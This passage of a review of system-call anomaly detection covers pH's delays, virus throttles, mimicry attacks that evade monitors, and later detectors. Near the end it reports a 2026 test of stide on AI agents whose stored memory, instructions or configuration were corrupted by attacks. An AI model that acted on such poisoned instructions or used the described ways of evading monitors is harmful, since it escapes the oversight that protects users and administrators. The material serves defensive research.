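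The school's server, which had the most regular work, needed one intervention every five days. The home computer did worst, partly because Somayaji often changed how he used it and partly because he had set pH to accept profiles after two quiet days instead of seven. On all four machines, most anomalies passed without anyone intervening, as graduated response is supposed to allow. But counting interventions depends on somebody noticing a slow program and blaming pH, and people may notice less on a server that nobody sits in front of.

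These rates also come from settings under which pH would have missed most of the attacks. Somayaji had set the execve threshold to 10 anomalies, so high that pH almost never used its execve response, whereas stopping overflows and back doors required a threshold of 1. He tried the lower threshold on his home computer and reports that the last two weeks of that trial required 1.6 interventions a day, about a fifth of them because of his own experiments. Only 80 of the 1,467 programs had a working profile by then, so there were fewer programs for pH to delay. Each intervention was also more urgent than before, because a suspended program stays suspended for two days unless somebody releases it.

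His account of using pH suggests what those interventions were like. When a new graphical tool ran df, the standard command for showing free disk space, with options he didn't normally use, pH delayed it. Removing a scheduled job made cron look abnormal. When he bought a printer in December 2001, its software required a new version of the C library, which almost every program on the machine uses, so he had to cancel all the working profiles. He writes that he began to wonder how pH would react before he tried anything new on the computer.

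### Weaknesses the authors admitted

Somayaji and Forrest acknowledged that pH was always at risk of learning an intrusion as normal behavior. If an attack takes place during training, its pairs go into the profile. After training, an attacker who can repeat an attack that produces few anomalies may get pH to tolerate it, as would have happened with lprcp. Raising the limit on the total makes this harder, but pH then also delays harmless new behavior for longer.

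An attacker can also provoke false alarms to deny service to others. Random data sent to a web server may make it behave in unusual but harmless ways, and pH then slows the server down for everybody. A successful defense can also deny service. With the execve threshold at 1, the SSH back door would have left an anomaly on the main server process's record, and pH would have delayed every later login by two days until somebody restarted the server or cleared the record. Somayaji suggested a separate program that restarts any server pH delays, although some connections would still fail during the restart. He also described an attacker who sets off false alarms until the administrator switches pH off, and then carries out the real attack.

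The 2000 version also let any user of the machine read the stored profiles. Somayaji and Forrest noted that an attacker could use them to design an attack that is harder to detect.

pH remained a research system. Its project page, *pH* (2008), offers a version for the Linux 2.6.26 kernel. Later Findlay (2020), in *Host-Based Anomaly Detection with Extended BPF*, an undergraduate thesis that Somayaji supervised, returned to the idea using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel.

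### Slowing down network connections

Delay was more successful as a defense in networking. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson proposed limiting how fast a computer can connect to machines it has not contacted recently. A computer in ordinary use makes few such connections, while a fast-spreading worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, attempts as many as it can.

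Twycross and Williamson built a virus throttle at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol and described it in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003). Their program keeps a list of five recently contacted addresses. Connections to those addresses go through at once, and others wait in a queue that releases one address per second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the program blocks all new connections. They call the delay a "benign response" and cite pH as another example.

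The throttle stopped the Nimda worm on an infected machine in a quarter of a second. Without the throttle, Nimda infected all 16 machines on a test network in just over 20 minutes. Installing the throttle on a quarter or half of the machines reduced the worm's traffic but didn't slow the infection. With three quarters of the machines protected, the worm reached only about half of them in the same time, and with all of them protected it didn't spread.

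The throttle has an easier task than pH because it uses one fixed limit instead of learning a profile for every program. Twycross and Williamson report that in early tests it produced no false positives on their recorded legitimate traffic. However, it only works against fast worms, since a worm that tries one new address per second would never fill the queue.

Hewlett-Packard later included the technique in a commercial network product, and other researchers studied rate limits for internet name servers and peer-to-peer networks. Sana Security's commercial system-call monitoring product blocked anomalous file operations instead of delaying them. In 2008, Forrest and colleagues still listed graduated response among their more controversial principles.

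## The mimicry critique, later detectors and the method's influence

pH can only slow down an attack that looks abnormal. David Wagner and Drew Dean (2001), and later Wagner and Paolo Soto (2002), found that an attacker who knows a program's profile may be able to make an attack look normal to a monitor that sees only the order of system calls. Researchers call this a mimicry attack.

The finding limits what the earlier tests show, because the people who wrote the attacks used from 1996 to 2002 had no such monitor to evade. Detecting their attacks doesn't show that the method would catch an attacker who was trying to avoid it. The 96.9% detection rate that Warrender and colleagues measured in 1999 applies to a fixed collection of attacks, and an informed attacker could evade detection much more often.

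The mimicry critique also weakens the argument for layered defenses that Hofmeyr and colleagues made in 1998. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get past all three. But an attacker who has learned to get past one layer faces only the other two, so 1% of attacks succeed.

### Does the attacker know the profile?

Forrest and colleagues replied to the critique in their 2008 retrospective. They pointed out that a mimicry attack needs injected code, which means the attacker must get the program to run their own instructions, typically through a memory overflow. Someone who exploits a configuration mistake doesn't have that much control. This is true, but a large class of common attacks did inject code, so the requirement doesn't rule out mimicry in those cases.

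They also argued that the attacker needs precise knowledge of the profile on the particular machine. The program's source code is not enough, because profiles differ between sites. They cited lpr, where only 29% of MIT's profile also appeared in the University of New Mexico's, so an attack designed for one site would be less likely to work at the other.

That figure comes from one program at two sites, and Forrest and colleagues acknowledge in their retrospective that nobody had thoroughly investigated how well such differences protect against mimicry. They also give less encouraging figures from Somayaji, who compared pH's profiles of the same programs on three machines with the same version of the operating system. On average, the profiles differed in only 22–25% of their lookahead pairs. Pairs are a coarser pattern than whole sequences, which may partly explain why these profiles differed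 less than those of lpr. Forrest and colleagues cite both results as clear support for diversity, but a difference of about a quarter seems a weak obstacle to an attacker.

An attack uses only a few patterns, so whether those few are normal on the target machine matters more than how much two whole profiles overlap. The lprcp attack looked almost the same against both sites' profiles. An attacker who already has an account on the machine may also be able to find out what is normal there. The 2000 version of pH would have allowed this because its profiles were readable. The reply is more convincing when an attacker wants to attack thousands of machines at once and can't study each of them.

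By 2008, other researchers had partly automated the design of mimicry attacks. Forrest and colleagues conceded that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade "virtually any system call-based monitoring system" if that system is the only defense. They did not know how feasible this would be on a machine that also protected its memory, for example by loading programs at unpredictable addresses.

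### What later detectors added

Many researchers responded by having the monitor check more than the order of calls. Some had it check the calls' arguments, such as the name of the file to open, which the 1996 profile ignores. Gaurav Tandon and Philip Chan (2006) combined rules about call order with rules about arguments. This detected more attacks, but including arguments made their system 4 to 10 times slower. Christopher Kruegel and colleagues (2003) modeled only the arguments, including the usual length of text strings and the characters in them. Their system added little overhead and worked mainly against buffer overflows, which often involve unusually long strings.

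R. Sekar and colleagues (2001) recorded which place in the program's code made each system call. A read by the code that loads a configuration file then counts as a different event from a read by the code that receives a message. Their model was a finite-state automaton, a map of places in the code and the system calls that may lead from one to the next. Unlike a short window, it can represent loops and connections between distant calls. According to Forrest and colleagues, it detected attacks more accurately, produced fewer false positives and settled on a stable profile about ten times faster than a model based on short sequences. However, the monitor has to read information from the process's memory at every call.

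Henry Feng and colleagues (2003) added information from the call stack, which lists the functions the program has entered but not yet finished. Each entry includes a return address, the place where the program will continue when that function finishes. Many parts of a program may use the same routine for writing files, and the return addresses show which part called it. Using this information further improved detection and reduced false positives.

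The call-stack method adds some overhead, although Forrest and colleagues describe it as adding none. In *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, Gao, Reiter and Song (2004) timed a compilation of the Linux kernel with and without extracting return addresses. Extracting them increased the total time from 80.2 to 84.9 seconds, or 5.9%, and the time spent inside the kernel by 26.9%. The slowdown is moderate for most programs, but would be greater for one that makes system calls constantly.

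The same study compared how well different monitors resist mimicry. Gao and colleagues trained them on two file-transfer servers and two configurations of the Apache web server, using between four and nine million calls. They varied three things:

- whether the monitor recorded only the call, or also its place in the code, or also all the return addresses
- whether it treated calls singly or in groups that normally occur together
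- how many of these units it remembered

For each combination, Gao and colleagues searched exhaustively for the shortest version of one common attack that would go undetected. Recording more information or keeping a longer history made that version longer, and sometimes ruled it out. On one Apache configuration, a monitor that checked return addresses but kept only one call in memory would have missed an attack of 28 calls. With two calls in memory, it would have detected every version of the attack. They recommended always checking return addresses, grouping calls and keeping the last two groups in memory.

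They did not measure false positives because they assumed that the training data contained all of a program's normal behavior, although they knew that a more sensitive monitor might produce more of them. They also found that an attacker can forge return addresses to carry out a mimicry attack despite call-stack checks. Doing so requires detailed knowledge of the program and makes the attack code larger, which can stop the attack if the vulnerability leaves little room for code.

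Other researchers, including Wagner and Dean in their 2001 paper, used static analysis to derive the model from the program's code instead of from observed runs. A model that contains every path the code allows produces no false positives. It also needs no training, so it is ready as soon as the program is installed, and no attack can be recorded as normal behavior.

But the model also accepts legal paths that normal use never takes, such as one through a debugging feature that an administrator forgot to turn off. Hofmeyr and colleagues had made the same objection to handwritten specifications in 1998. Jonathon Giffin and colleagues (2005) reduced the problem by including the program's configuration and command-line options in the analysis. Static analysis can also be difficult. Some methods need the source code, and compiled programs for x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs, are hard to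 analyze because their instructions vary in length and the destination of a jump may not be clear until the program runs. Gao and colleagues left static analysis out of their comparison partly because of this difficulty with x86 programs.

A few groups monitored other events instead of system calls, such as calls to library functions or Java methods. Monitoring individual machine instructions could detect attacks better still, but it slowed programs by up to 50%.

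### A commercial product and the authors' verdict

Sana Security marketed Primary Response, a product based on the group's method, for protecting servers. Its first layer blocked all kinds of injected code, which would also stop mimicry attacks that depend on such code. The second layer blocked anomalous calls that manipulated files. Sana chose file operations because most programs handle their failure better than the failure of other calls. The product also profiled the arguments of file-related calls to reduce false positives and to catch attacks that change only the arguments.

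This design fits the 2008 concession, since system-call monitoring was no longer the only defense. But it's hard to judge how well the design worked, because Forrest and colleagues give no detection or false-positive rates for it.

In the same retrospective, they assessed how the five design principles they had taken from living systems had fared. They considered diversity widely adopted, but graduated response and adaptability (a defense's ability to keep learning as the system changes) still controversial.

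They thought other researchers had largely ignored the remaining two principles, generic mechanisms and autonomy. A generic mechanism covers many kinds of attack without being provably secure against any of them. An autonomous one works in real time without human guidance, which favors simple methods. Some later statistical models needed several passes through all their data, so they could not learn while the system was running. The authors knew of no paper that proposed a simpler way to monitor system calls than theirs. They were assessing their own ideas, and they offered no systematic survey to support these judgments.

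The group also influenced later work by publishing its traces and software, which other researchers used to repeat the experiments, test new models and devise attacks on the method. In *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018), Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues begin their table of system-call detectors with the 1996 paper. At least nine later detectors in the table used the University of New Mexico's data, the most recent in 2015. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues also describe sequences of six to eight calls as strong choices, though Tan and Maxion's analysis of the number six suggests some caution.

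The effect on everyday security was much smaller. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues report that misuse detection, which looks for known attacks, still dominated in practice because commercial developers had concentrated on it. It also produces fewer false positives than anomaly detection.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, trace learned host-based detection back to system-call sequences, but many of the current detectors they review use provenance graphs instead. A provenance graph records which of a machine's processes, files and network connections acted on which others, so it can link the steps of an attack that involves several programs.

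Switching to provenance data did not solve the old problems. Heinzl and Nissl note that mimicry also works against provenance detectors, and that accuracy on standard test data overstates how well these detectors perform under more realistic conditions. False positives also remain common. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) includes tests on a computer where unfamiliar processes appeared every day. The detectors trained on one day's activity and then monitored the following week. About half the false positives from two of them, Magic and Flash, involved activities that were rare but present in the training data. Rare but normal behavior had also caused t-stide's extra false alarms in 1999.

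Some researchers still work with the call sequences themselves. Gungor, Kale and colleagues designed a detector for small devices with little computing power (*LIGHT-HIDS*, 2025). Tao, Tang and colleagues built one called ReSHID (*A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework*, 2026). Chen, Denis and colleagues tested stide on AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands and editing files on the user's computer (*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, 2026).

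| | LIGHT-HIDS | ReSHID | Stide on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Order of calls | Calls with their arguments | Windows of six calls |
| Training | Normal runs only | Normal runs and labeled attacks | Normal runs only |
| Model | Small neural network, then an outlier detector | Short sequences for each file or other resource, combined by a neural network | Stored sequences, with one profile per type of work |
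| Data | Password guessing and SQL injection, from a public data set | 1,309 benign and 329 malicious samples | 176 training runs; 60 normal and 55 attack runs for testing |
| Result | F1 of 0.973 for password guessing, 0.766 for SQL injection | 0.46% false positives, 0.77% of attacks missed | 58 of 60 normal runs flagged, no attacks missed |

(F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. A perfect detector scores 1.)

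LIGHT-HIDS is the closer of the two new detectors to the 1996 method, because it uses only the order of calls and learns only from normal behavior. Its neural network turns each sequence into a short list of numbers, and training pulls the lists for normal sequences close together. The outlier detector then scores how far a new sequence is from the rest, and LIGHT-HIDS flags it if the score is more than two standard deviations above the average for normal sequences. Gungor and colleagues assume that normal scores roughly follow a bell curve, which would put about 2.3% of normal sequences above that threshold.

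The detector had the highest F1 score on both kinds of attack and was up to 75 times faster than the strongest alternatives. But it did much worse on SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, than on the other kind. This is possibly because the database server makes much the same kinds of calls as it does for a legitimate query. The best of the other detectors had an F1 of only 0.735 on SQL injection.

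When a monitor combines the calls of several processes, neighboring calls may be unrelated because the processes take turns running. ReSHID therefore regroups the calls by the file, network connection or other resource they act on. In an example from Tao and colleagues, ransomware uses one thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others) to read a file and another to overwrite it. Regrouping puts the two steps next to each other. A second stage combines the activity of related processes. When Tao and colleagues removed this stage, false positives rose from 0.46% to 5.4%.

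They compared ReSHID with four other detectors on the same data. One had a slightly lower false positive rate, 0.34%, but missed 10.8% of attacks. Another missed only 0.54% but had three times as many false positives as ReSHID. ReSHID had the best balance, and its error rates look very good beside the earlier ones. However, it learned from labeled attacks, so the results don't show how it would handle kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. No experiment included an attacker who tried to evade it. Even ReSHID's false positive rate of 0.46% could be a lot in daily use, because a computer with 10,000 comparable program runs a day would produce 46 false alarms.

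The stide test had by far the worst results. The attacks corrupted an agent's stored memory, instructions or configuration, which the agent also has to change in its ordinary work. Stide flagged every attack, but it also flagged almost every legitimate run, including 26 of the 28 in which the agent did not change those files. If attacks and legitimate runs were equally common, only 51% of alarms would be correct.

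Part of the explanation is the strict rule that Chen and colleagues used. They flagged a whole run if it contained a single unfamiliar window, with no adjustable threshold like the one stide had in 1999. They also had only 35 to 51 training runs for each type of work. But an agent is difficult for this method in any case, because it runs whatever commands its current task requires and is therefore less predictable than a privileged program.
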